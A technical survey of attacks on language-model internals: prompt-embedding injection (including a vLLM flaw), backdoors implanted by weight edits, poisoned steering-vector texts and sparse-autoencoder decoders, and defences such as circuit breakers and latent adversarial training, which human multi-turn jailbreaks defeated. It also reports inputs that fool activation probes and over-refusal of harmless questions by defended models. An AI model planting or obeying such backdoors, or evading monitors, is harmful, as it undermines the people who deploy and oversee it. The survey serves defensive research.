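vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, also accepts vectors openly, letting clients send *prompt embeddings* in place of text. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution*, the feature exists so that advanced applications can pass vectors they have already computed. It was the subject of a security warning in November 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1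 loaded these vectors without sufficient checks. A malformed vector could corrupt the server's memory, crash the server and possibly let the sender run code on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and assumes that the attacker has some privileges on the system, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* says the attack needs no authentication.

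This was an ordinary software bug, and none of these accounts describes anyone using it to steer a model. It shows, however, that a server can support embedding injection as a feature. Fixing the bug stops malformed vectors from corrupting memory, but a well-formed vector an attacker has optimised against the model would still pass the check.

An attacker could also inject vectors less directly, through a shared cache. The vectors that Fort changed at the start of the prompt can affect later tokens only through the cached keys and values, so writing the same keys and values into the cache would have the same effect. The change would reach every request that reused that part of the cache. The attacker would first have to break into the serving system or find a flaw in how it separates users. Fort did not carry out this attack, but the architecture would allow it.

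### Models split across machines

Operators sometimes run the first layers of a network on one machine and the rest on another. The first machine sends its activations to the second, and anyone who controls the first machine or the connection can replace them. Fort reports that his attack worked equally well on activations beyond the first layer, which suggests that a split language model would be vulnerable.

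An experiment on image classifiers seems to show the opposite. In *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023), Zhang, Abdi and colleagues studied a network split between a mobile device and a server, with an attacker on the connection between them. They compared changes to the image with changes of the same maximum size to the network's intermediate values. The table shows how often one gradient-based attack made the ResNet152 network misclassify the image, at the smallest and largest of the five size limits tested.

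| Values the attacker changes | Smallest limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Output of the first block | 65.5% | 99.1% |
| Output of the third block | 43.1% | 98.5% |
| Output of the last block | 1.6% | 7.3% |

Attacks on intermediate values did not succeed more often than attacks on the image at any of the five limits, and they succeeded less often as the split moved deeper. Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a given loss of information does more damage when it happens earlier, since the remaining layers amplify it.

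The result offers little reassurance about language models because it depends on a limit on the size of the attacker's changes. At the largest limit, splitting the network after the first or third block gave almost no protection. An attacker who alters a picture may have to keep the change invisible to people, but nobody looks at intermediate activations, and neither Schwinn and colleagues nor Fort limited the size of their changes. Images are also already continuous, so an attacker gains no new kind of freedom by moving inside an image network, whereas inside a language model the attacker can choose any vector instead of being restricted to tokens.

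### A proof that no prompt matches

Steering and injection both put a model into unusual internal states. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce the same state as steering. The mapping from prompts to activations is not *surjective*, meaning that it doesn't reach every point in the activation space.

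A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activations at any given layer. Suppose activations were single numbers and prompts could produce only 1, 4 and 9. Adding a random number v to the activation 1 would almost never give exactly 4 or 9, the other values that prompts could produce.

Real steering vectors aren't random. Difference in means derives them from the same weights that determine the reachable states, so a vector could conceivably hit one of those states systematically. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues take any two different prompts and define

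g(Θ) = ‖h(Θ) + v(Θ) − r(Θ)‖²

Here Θ stands for all the model's weights, h + v is the steered activation on the first prompt, and r is the ordinary activation on the second. The function g is zero exactly when the two activations are equal. It is also *real-analytic*, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights fall in with probability zero. For example, x² − 1 is −1 at x = 0, so it isn't zero everywhere, and it is zero only at 1 and −1.

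The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights for which g is positive. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand, for instance by setting most weights to zero so that the model just passes on a token's position. A match therefore has probability zero for each pair of prompts, and also across all pairs, because there are finitely many. An attacker could still choose v to force a match at one token, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the two runs would almost surely differ at the next.

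The theorems assume randomly initialized weights, a finite number of gradient steps in training, and smooth activation functions. To get from random to trained weights, they rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations. The contrast prompts must also vary in length and in their tokens, which is easy to satisfy. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, so it doesn't cover the rounding in quantized models. It also covers only the addition of a fixed vector, not directional ablation, which removes a different amount from each activation. Its hand-built examples rely on position vectors added to the embeddings, while current Llama, Qwen and Gemma models encode position inside attention. The proof can probably be extended to that way of encoding position, but the published version doesn't include the extension.

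Mishra and colleagues tested three models of about one billion parameters or fewer, with ten prompts for refusal steering and ten for an "evil" persona. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches the target, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no matching first token in any model. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual.

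This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original. Another experiment tested longer prompts by placing up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the new request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. No experiment can test every possible prompt, so the general claim depends on the proof.

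### Different states, same behaviour

The theorem is about matching the steered activations exactly, which a prompt doesn't have to do to produce the same behaviour. It applies even when the steering vector is too small to change the text. The original prompt then produces the same reply with or without steering, although the activations differ. The absence of an exact match therefore doesn't show that no prompt can produce the behaviour.

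A prompt can also have nearly the same effect as a larger change. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first number of an activation is above 3, and steering moves a harmful request's activation from (6, 4) to (2, 4). Even if no prompt produces exactly (2, 4), a rewording of the request that produces (2.1, 3.8) would still avoid the refusal. The nonsense string that suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B had this kind of effect.

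The many-example prompts show that text can produce similar behaviour through quite different activations. Mishra and colleagues found the same with a simpler attack, which forces the reply to begin with "Here". On Llama-3 8B, this attack raised the share of 572 harmful requests that received no refusal phrase from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. On a version of the model with latent adversarial training, forcing the first word never worked, but steering succeeded on 91.0% of the requests.

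Mishra and colleagues sometimes say their result shows that no prompt elicits the steered *behaviour*, but their proof doesn't establish this. They are still right that a successful steering attack doesn't show that a prompt attack exists, and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Models that resist tampering poorly might also tend to resist prompt attacks poorly, even if steering a single model reveals little about how it responds to prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in which unlearning had suppressed hazardous biology knowledge. Most were checkpoints from different stages of training with eight unlearning methods, one of which used circuit breakers.

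They tried five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on each model and measured how much accuracy it regained on multiple-choice biology questions. The tampering included embedding injection, changes to activations, pruning and fine-tuning. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, because otherwise an optimised vector could have forced the model to give the right answers, as Fort's results suggest.

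Models that regained more accuracy under embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning, or fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to regain more under prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then compared the results with those from a UK AI Security Institute attack that most of the team had never seen. These correlations were weaker, and only those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning were clear. Many of the 65 models came from the same training runs, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would.

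Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a more useful upper estimate of how much accuracy attacks could recover. The better of two such attacks recovered at least as much accuracy as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the institute's attack on 60. A single training step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the models.

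However, an upper estimate can be much too high. In the best model from one unlearning method, prompts raised accuracy from 24% to 38%, while tampering raised it to 71%, about the level of the original Llama. Better prompts might close part of that gap, but the experiment didn't measure how much. Tampering results did help Che and colleagues predict the worst case when combined with results from prompt attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

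The evidence for refusal is weaker. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five prompt attacks. Tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that takes several turns of conversation. Nine related models are too few to settle this, but *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that standardises tampering attacks and their scoring, should make larger comparisons easier.

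## Implanting hidden behaviour through internals

Most of the attacks described so far disable a safeguard, so their effect appears whenever someone sends a harmful request. An attacker with write access can also add a behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a *backdoor* and the condition its *trigger*. Attackers who remove a model's refusals usually want to use the result themselves, but a backdoor is meant for other people to use unknowingly. The victim might be a company that downloads a model, steering vector or sparse autoencoder that the attacker has altered. Once the company starts using the file, the attacker needs no further access to its machines.

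### A weight edit that waits for a trigger

Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, describes a backdoored coding model that works normally until its input contains "Synacktiv", the name of the security company that published the article, and then writes insecure code. The attacker has no access to the training process and can only download the weights, change a few of them and publish the result.

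A small edit could be enough to implant hidden behaviour because each neuron in an MLP measures how well the residual stream matches one learned pattern, then adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that match. If a neuron responds to "Synacktiv", for instance, its vector might add information about cybersecurity. Changing that vector changes what the model does when the name appears.

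Suppose an MLP has three patterns. Ordinary prompts give scores such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), while the trigger gives (1, 2, 2). If the attacker adds a vector c to the third pattern's output vector, ordinary prompts are unaffected because their third score is zero, but the trigger adds 2c to the residual stream. If c points against the refusal direction, the trigger makes a refusal less likely. A real model has no pattern reserved for the trigger, so the attacker has to find a combination of patterns that the trigger activates and ordinary prompts barely use.

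Trodet's article, the first of a planned series of three, shows how to detect the trigger inside the model and leaves the weight edit to the second part. He averaged the MLP's pattern scores at the last token of each trigger, then measured how closely the scores at all the other tokens matched this average. The company's name stood out by the second layer and polite phrases almost as early, but function names that suggest a remote connection didn't stand out until the middle layers. A direction for the Harry Potter books also responded to related terms nearby. Trodet shows heat maps only for the prompts he used to compute the directions, so the separation might be less clean on new text. Detecting a trigger also doesn't prove that an edit could reliably tie it to a chosen output.

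Trodet used activation patching to find where an edit might work. Llama 3.1 8B completed a sentence about Synacktiv's home country with "France", but not after he added noise to the name's embeddings. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the name's last token brought the answer back, as did restoring attention outputs near the end of the prompt. He concludes that the MLPs recall the fact and attention later moves it to where the model uses it. A trigger can also be broader than a name, and he reports that *Concept-ROT* (2024) tied hidden behaviour to whole subjects such as computer science.

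Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) carried out and measured a complete attack of this kind in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. Earlier edits had tied the trigger to an opening such as "Sure", but the model often agreed and then gave harmless advice. Yin and colleagues tied the trigger to a shift in activations from refusing towards complying, and restricted the edit to directions that a sample of ordinary inputs hardly used. The table shows their results for Llama-3 8B, with harmful answers scored by StrongREJECT.

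| Version of Llama-3 8B | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.0% | 1.4% | 100% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 85.8% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| Triggered edit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Same edit without the restriction | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |

Ablation produced more harmful answers than the triggered edit, but anyone testing the model would notice it. The triggered edit worked about half the time and was nearly undetectable otherwise. Ablation reduced the model's ability much more than Arditi and colleagues found in the same model. The two papers used mostly different tests, so the 56% figure may reflect the choice of tests as much as the effect of ablation.

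The restriction is approximate, because the sample of ordinary inputs is finite and real activations are rarely exactly zero in any direction. On another set of harmful requests, the edit raised the rate without the trigger from 17.8% to 25.4%. A careful tester who had the original model's results could notice that increase.

### What tests of an edited model would find

The edit to Llama-3 raised its rate of harmful answers on the main safety test from 1.4% to 2.3% and lowered its mathematics score from 74.6% to 74.0%. Someone who ran only these two tests would not find either change suspicious. Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT* used a simpler edit, which implanted a false fact without a trigger. The company also argued that an edited model could still pass standard benchmarks.

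Searching for a trigger quickly becomes impractical as its length grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible triggers of one token and 2.5 billion of two. *Stealth edits to large language models* describes a small weight change that sets the model's response to a single prompt, which a tester would almost never guess. If the trigger is a whole subject, such as computer science, a tester is much more likely to hit it by accident, but would still have to notice that something was wrong with the answer, and insecure code can look normal.

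Methods that find laboratory backdoors may do worse on real ones. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that researchers usually plant backdoors by low-effort fine-tuning, and that a model backdoored this crudely would be unlikely to reach production.

Another option is to stop the trigger from working. Yin and colleagues tried two defences that inspect the input and one that reminds the model to behave safely. The defences cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3 with the trigger present from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%, still at least ten times the unedited model's rate. Their example trigger was a meaningless pair of letters, and an ordinary word would probably be harder to filter out.

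Comparing the weights with those of a trusted original avoids the need to search for the trigger. If the publisher claims to offer an exact copy, any difference proves that someone changed it. But many published models are fine-tuned versions whose weights legitimately differ from the original, and a malicious edit could be hidden among those changes. The comparison also works only if nobody has tampered with the original.

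### Steering vectors with a hidden purpose

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023) is an early account of how an attacker could hide a malicious change in a steering vector instead of the weights. Wang and Shu ran a chat model and a less aligned model on the same prompts, averaged the differences between their activations, and added the resulting vector at one middle layer. In their scenario, the attacker offers the altered system as an online service or on a model-sharing platform. The user's prompt stays the same, so a prompt filter has nothing to detect.

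On 500 harmful instructions, the vector reduced refusals from 82% to 2% in Vicuna 7B and from 76% to 48% in Llama-2 7B. A prompt attack that adds an optimised suffix reduced Llama-2's refusals further, to 16%. Wang and Shu counted refusals by searching for phrases, and they mention that the steered model wrote a poor program for sending spam.

Although this attack is called a "trojan", its vector acts on every prompt, with no secret trigger, so a basic safety test of the running system would reveal the drop in refusals. Wang and Shu suggest checking that a deployed model contains no additional files. That would catch a vector stored separately, but it would miss a fixed vector, which an attacker can save in the weights as a bias term. It would also miss the edit by Yin and colleagues, which needs no extra file.

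Even a small steering vector may be enough to change a model's behaviour. Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025), in *Steering in the Shadows*, report a region of the residual stream where the model amplifies small changes that point in the right direction. For example, if a change grew by 20% at each layer, it would be about 38 times as large after 20 layers. The change can also grow from one generated token to the next. Their attack concentrates a limited amount of steering on the most sensitive layers and tokens. They found that it caused large shifts in four traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, in several open-weight models, while the models stayed coherent and kept their general abilities. Limiting the size of steering vectors would therefore be an unreliable defence.

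### Poisoning the examples behind a vector

Both these attacks need control over the running model. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* shows that an attacker can instead tamper with the texts from which other people compute a steering vector. Users already share such texts, along with finished vectors. In the paper's scenario, the attacker offers a package containing example texts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector was correctly computed from the texts. The user recomputes the vector, reads the texts, tests the vector on a few harmless prompts and finds nothing wrong.

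The researchers tested packages that made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B write in Spanish, French, lowercase or bold. Each package used 20 prompts, once with the instruction to write that way and once without it. An automated search replaced about 120 tokens (words or word pieces) across the 40 texts, roughly 4% to 6% of those it could change, and left the instructions intact. Most replacements were near-synonyms, such as "message" for "letter", though a few were odder, such as "receipt" for "recipe".

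The attack works because difference in means captures every average difference between the two groups of texts, even those unrelated to the advertised effect. Suppose the first number of an activation measures refusal, the second measures Spanish, and the clean vector is (0, 4). The attacker changes words so that the average refusal value falls by 1 in the texts with the Spanish instruction and rises by 1 in the others. Each word contributes very little, but the difference between the averages becomes (−2, 4).

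At strength 2, the clean vector moves a harmful request from (6, 4) to (6, 12), while the poisoned one moves it to (2, 12). If the model refuses whenever the first number is above 3, it refuses with the clean vector and answers with the poisoned one. A harmless request at (1, 2) gets an answer in Spanish with either vector, so testing on harmless prompts doesn't reveal the attack.

The paper attributes this to *entanglement*, meaning that activations represent the advertised style and refusal in the same space, with no guarantee that the two directions stay separate. The clean vectors were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with absolute cosines of at most 0.10. After the attack, the vectors' cosines with the reverse of the refusal direction were between 0.22 and 0.59. The style and refusal therefore didn't need to overlap beforehand, as long as the wording of the texts could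 move both.

With the poisoned vectors, models gave harmful answers to between 20% and 55% of requests, depending on the model and style. With the clean vectors, the rate stayed below 11% in seven of the eight cases. In six cases, the advertised style appeared at a rate within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's, and in the other two it appeared more often. The lowercase vector for Gemma was poorly suited to hiding the attack, because even the clean version rarely produced lowercase text.

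Recomputing the vector from the same texts gives (−2, 4) again, so it doesn't expose the attack. The certificate proves that nobody changed the vector after computing it, but the attack is in the texts used to compute it. Reading the texts helps little. When asked to look for harmful or manipulated entries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts and none of 320 clean ones. Eleven of the 17 came from a single prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the search had replaced "refrigerator" with words that sounded inappropriate in a request involving a child. An attacker could run the same check and remove any flagged texts before publishing.

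Removing the component along the refusal direction works much better. In the example, it turns (−2, 4) back into (0, 4). In the experiment, it closed 82% of the gap in harmful answers between the poisoned and clean vectors, with little effect on style. The same correction helped much less with the trait vectors that Li and colleagues tested, probably because those vectors also affected safety in other ways, whereas the poisoned ones were optimised to overlap with this direction.

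An attacker who knows about the correction could try to keep the overlap below a limit. When the researchers imposed a limit of 0.10 in the case where the attack had worked best, harmful answers fell from 55% to 5.7%, close to the clean vector's 4.3%. But the attacker in this test still targeted the same refusal direction, not one of the others that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

Each vector uses only 20 prompts, so users could also write their own examples, which would remove the attacker from the process. They would still need to test the vector on harmful requests, because a clean vector can also weaken refusal. With the clean lowercase vector, Gemma gave harmful answers to 25% of requests.

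### A sparse autoencoder with an altered decoder

In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only the decoder, which turns the active features back into an activation. They left the encoder, which picks those features, unchanged. In the earlier example, two features are active at 5 and 2, and the decoder returns 5p + 2q. If an attacker replaces p with p + 0.1c, a user inspecting the features still sees 5 and 2, but the decoder returns an extra 0.5c. If the system puts the decoded activation back into the model, c can change what the model writes, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

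The experiment used a harmless payload, a line of code that prints "Hello World". Ahlers and colleagues first asked each model to include the line in its answers to programming tasks. They then trained the decoder until the model gave similar answers without that instruction. They repeated this at every layer of three models and tested the result on 139 other tasks. With the original autoencoders, the models never inserted the line.

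In a second version, the model was supposed to insert the line only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, not 2023. The table shows how often the models inserted the line in the first version and how often they behaved as intended for both years in the second.

| Model | Line inserted, median layer | Line inserted, range over layers | Both years correct, median layer | Both years correct, best layer |
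|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 84.2–98.6% | 9.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | 66.9–95.0% | 10.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 50.4–97.8% | 14.0% | 68.3% |

The attack without a trigger worked at every layer, but the year trigger worked reliably only at some of Gemma's layers. At layers 0 to 9, Gemma got both years right on at least 95% of tasks, but at layer 10 it did so on only 7.9%. Each result comes from one training run, so some of this variation could be due to chance.

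Tests of coding ability would probably not expose the change. Compared with the original autoencoder, the altered one typically lowered the share of correct programs by 1.4 percentage points in Gemma and 0.4 in Qwen, and raised it by 12.2 points in Llama. Llama's original autoencoders did much more damage than the backdoor, reducing the share of correct programs from 67.6% without an autoencoder to 20.1% at the median layer, so many of them would be poor choices for a working system.

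Standard checks of autoencoder quality gave mixed results. The encoder was unchanged, so the same activation still produced the same features. At the nine layers examined, a measure of how well the model still predicts text changed by about half a percentage point or less in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen it fell by more, from 76.8% to 60.5% at one layer. But one of Qwen's original autoencoders scored only 21.5% at another layer, so 60.5% wouldn't look suspicious without the original for comparison.

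Users who only want to read features can avoid the attack by running the autoencoder on a copy of the activation, so the model's own activation is unchanged. Users who want to steer features can take the difference between the original activation x and the decoder's output x̂, and add it back to that output. The model then receives x̂ + (x − x̂) = x, whatever the attacker did to the decoder. This protection ends when the user changes a feature, because the change passes through the altered decoder.

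### Signatures, provenance and tests of the whole system

Yin and colleagues recommend signing published files, as do Ahlers and colleagues. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, so users can check that their copy is the one the publisher signed. This protects against someone who replaces the file on a download site, but not against a dishonest publisher or an insider who alters the file before signing. Yin and colleagues include insiders in their threat model, and also recommend controlling who can change a model's files.

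A provenance record states which data and training steps produced a file. If others can reproduce the file from that record, they can detect later edits. Reproducing a steering vector takes little compute, but reproducing a large model takes a lot. Even an accurate record offers little protection if the data were malicious from the start, as in the poisoned packages.

Ahlers and colleagues therefore also recommend testing the model and autoencoder together and comparing the answers with those from the model alone and from the model with a trusted autoencoder. The tests should vary details that shouldn't matter, such as formatting or the date. For example, their backdoor at Gemma's layer 6 never inserted the line when the year was given as 2023, but did so almost every time on the same tasks with 2024, so a test that used only 2023 would miss it. They didn't evaluate these defences or work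 out how large a difference should count as suspicious. That threshold may be hard to set for a component meant to change the model's answers.

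## Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

A signature can show that someone has changed a model's files, but it doesn't make the model harder to attack. In the summer of 2024, two research groups published training methods meant to do that. *Circuit breakers* divert a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful output, and *latent adversarial training* teaches a model to behave well while its activations are under attack. Both did well in their inventors' tests but much worse against later attacks.

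### Rerouting harmful activations

Refusal training mostly affects whether a model starts to answer. If an attack gets past that point, the model can still use the activations that produce harmful text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore targeted those activations directly. They argued that the internal states behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that elicited it, so training on harmful answers should also protect against unseen attacks.

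Their method, *representation rerouting*, uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, written by a model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3 8B already refused most harmful requests, and an example that triggers a refusal doesn't produce the activations the method is meant to change. For this model, the researchers therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers. They also added correct refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

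Training compares the original model with a copy whose weights are changing. Let h be the original's activation on some text and h′ the copy's activation on the same text. The loss on harmful text is

L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h·h′)/(‖h‖‖h′‖)

and the loss on the retain set is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

Suppose h is (4, 3) on a harmful text. The two models start out identical, so h′ is also (4, 3) and the cosine is 1. If training moves h′ to (3, 4), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. At (−3, 4) the two activations are perpendicular and the loss is zero. Moving h′ further, to (−4, −3), would make the cosine −1 but leave the loss at zero, so the loss doesn't push h′ past perpendicular. Making h′ longer doesn't lower the loss either, since (8, 6) still has a cosine of 1 with (4, 3). On harmless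 text, the loss is the distance between the two activations, so any change raises it. Moving an activation from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4) gives a loss of 0.5.

The total loss at step t of T shifts weight from the first term to the second:

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harm + α(t/2T) L_retain

For Llama-3, α was 10 and training took 150 steps. The two loss weights therefore started near 10 and 0, reached 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and ended at 5 each. The model first learns to divert harmful activations and is then trained increasingly to keep ordinary ones in place. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting at layers 10 and 20. They trained small added matrices instead of the model's full weights, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

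A model trained this way often starts producing gibberish when it begins a harmful answer, because the later layers no longer receive the activations they need to continue. In one example, the researchers supplied the first words of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, the model's activations diverged sharply from those of the original model, before it had generated any text.

### The original results

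Zou and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows attack success rates in percent, scored by HarmBench's classifier and checked by hand. The third column gives results for R2D2, an earlier defence that trains a model against optimised nonsense suffixes.

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
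|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Prompts rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding injection | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
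| Average over all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

R2D2 was better against suffixes, which it was trained on, and against translation, but it failed badly against most of the other attacks. Circuit breakers were not trained on any of these attacks and still reduced the average attack success rate by about 90%. They also worked in a model that processes images, where the success rate of attacks using optimised images fell from 91% to 14%. But when the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than training on broad ones.

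Average scores on six benchmarks of ordinary performance hardly changed, staying at 65.4% for Mistral and falling from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama-3. On 500 harmless requests from real users, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, and Llama-3's nearly tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Both rates were still lower than those of R2D2 (10.6%) and the hosted model Claude 3 Opus (20.6%).

Zou and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations was necessary. They trained probes on the same data to check every token of the reply and stop the model if any token looked harmful. They set the probes to refuse about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did. Over five tests on Llama-3, attacks succeeded on average 32.6% of the time with no defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. On Mistral, embedding injection succeeded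 less often against the neural probe (13.0%) than against circuit breakers (15.7%). Reading activations therefore gave most of the benefit of changing them, but the attacks weren't designed to fool the probe. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) shows that attackers can optimise inputs that produce harmful behaviour while the activations look normal to probes and similar monitors.

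### Training under attack

Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that break the model and trains the model to withstand them. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations instead, which avoids the slow search over tokens.

Sheshadri and colleagues treat the model as two functions. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into a reply. Each training example has a good reply y, usually a refusal, and a harmful reply ỹ. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, writes the whole procedure in one line:

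min_θ max_δ [L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)], with ‖δ‖ < ε

As before, the loss L is high for unlikely replies. The inner step searches for the perturbation δ, no longer than ε, that makes the refusal as unlikely and the harmful reply as likely as possible. The outer step then updates the weights θ to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely with δ still applied. The two steps alternate throughout training, so the attack adapts as the model improves.

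The limit ε has to be large enough for the search to expose weaknesses but small enough to keep harmful and harmless activations distinguishable. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first number of an activation is above 3. A harmful request gives (6, 4) and a harmless one gives (2, 2). If ε is 2, the search can only get the harmful request to (4, 4), and the model still refuses. If ε is slightly above 4, the search can reach (2, 4), and the model answers. The outer step then has to restore the refusal at (2, 4) without refusing the harmless request at (2, 2), so the model must learn to use the second number as well. At ε = 4.5, however, the search could move the harmful request to (2, 2), and no update could make the model refuse one and answer the other.

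Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limit by trial and error and perturbed only the prompt's activations, at four layers at once. They also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama-3 8B. The last column shows results for refusal training combined with perturbations to both the embeddings and later activations.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training under perturbation |
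|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised suffix | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus an optimised suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The true rates may be lower, since the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the successes their automated judge reported were mistakes. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The table doesn't show how much the perturbations to later layers contributed. In Llama-2 7B, perturbing only the embeddings had already reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, which left little room for further improvement.

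The method used about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, whereas R2D2 used 6,558 times as much. It was also hard to set up because results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Latent adversarial training also removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. In five models with backdoors, preference training alone left much of the harmful behaviour in place. For one of these models, a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores rated the triggered replies at −10.1 before any repair, −4.3 after preference training and 2.5 after preference training with perturbed activations. Without the trigger, the defender can't produce the activations that set off a backdoor, but the inner search can find similar ones. The experiment covered only backdoors created by fine-tuning, not direct weight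 edits like the one by Yin and colleagues.

### Attackers limited to text

The first serious challenge to both defences came from Li, Han and colleagues (2024) in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced testers to attack defended versions of Llama-3 8B through multi-turn conversations, without access to the model's internals. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it successful.

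| Defence | Best of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |

Successful attacks took an average of 14 minutes against circuit breakers and 17 minutes against latent adversarial training. Across all defences, over 90% of successful conversations took more than one turn, whereas Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations. The study didn't include an undefended model, so it doesn't show how much the defences slowed the testers.

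The testers' comments suggest why circuit breakers failed. Several noticed that particular words made the model produce gibberish, and that it kept answering if they avoided those words. The training seems to have tied the diversion partly to vocabulary and not only to harmful content. This also disrupted harmless use. One tester reported that a question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the reply mentioned disease, and after one such reply the conversation usually couldn't be recovered. The model with latent adversarial training didn't produce gibberish, but it sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) still lists over-refusal as the main weakness of circuit breakers. The original paper measured its low refusal rates on single requests, which may be why it missed much of this problem.

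Automated attacks have since caught up with the human testers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used a program that leads up to the harmful request over several turns. A language model judged 54.2% of these attacks successful against the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3, only slightly fewer than against the original. Its judgments weren't always right, so the study carried out five attacks by hand to confirm they worked.

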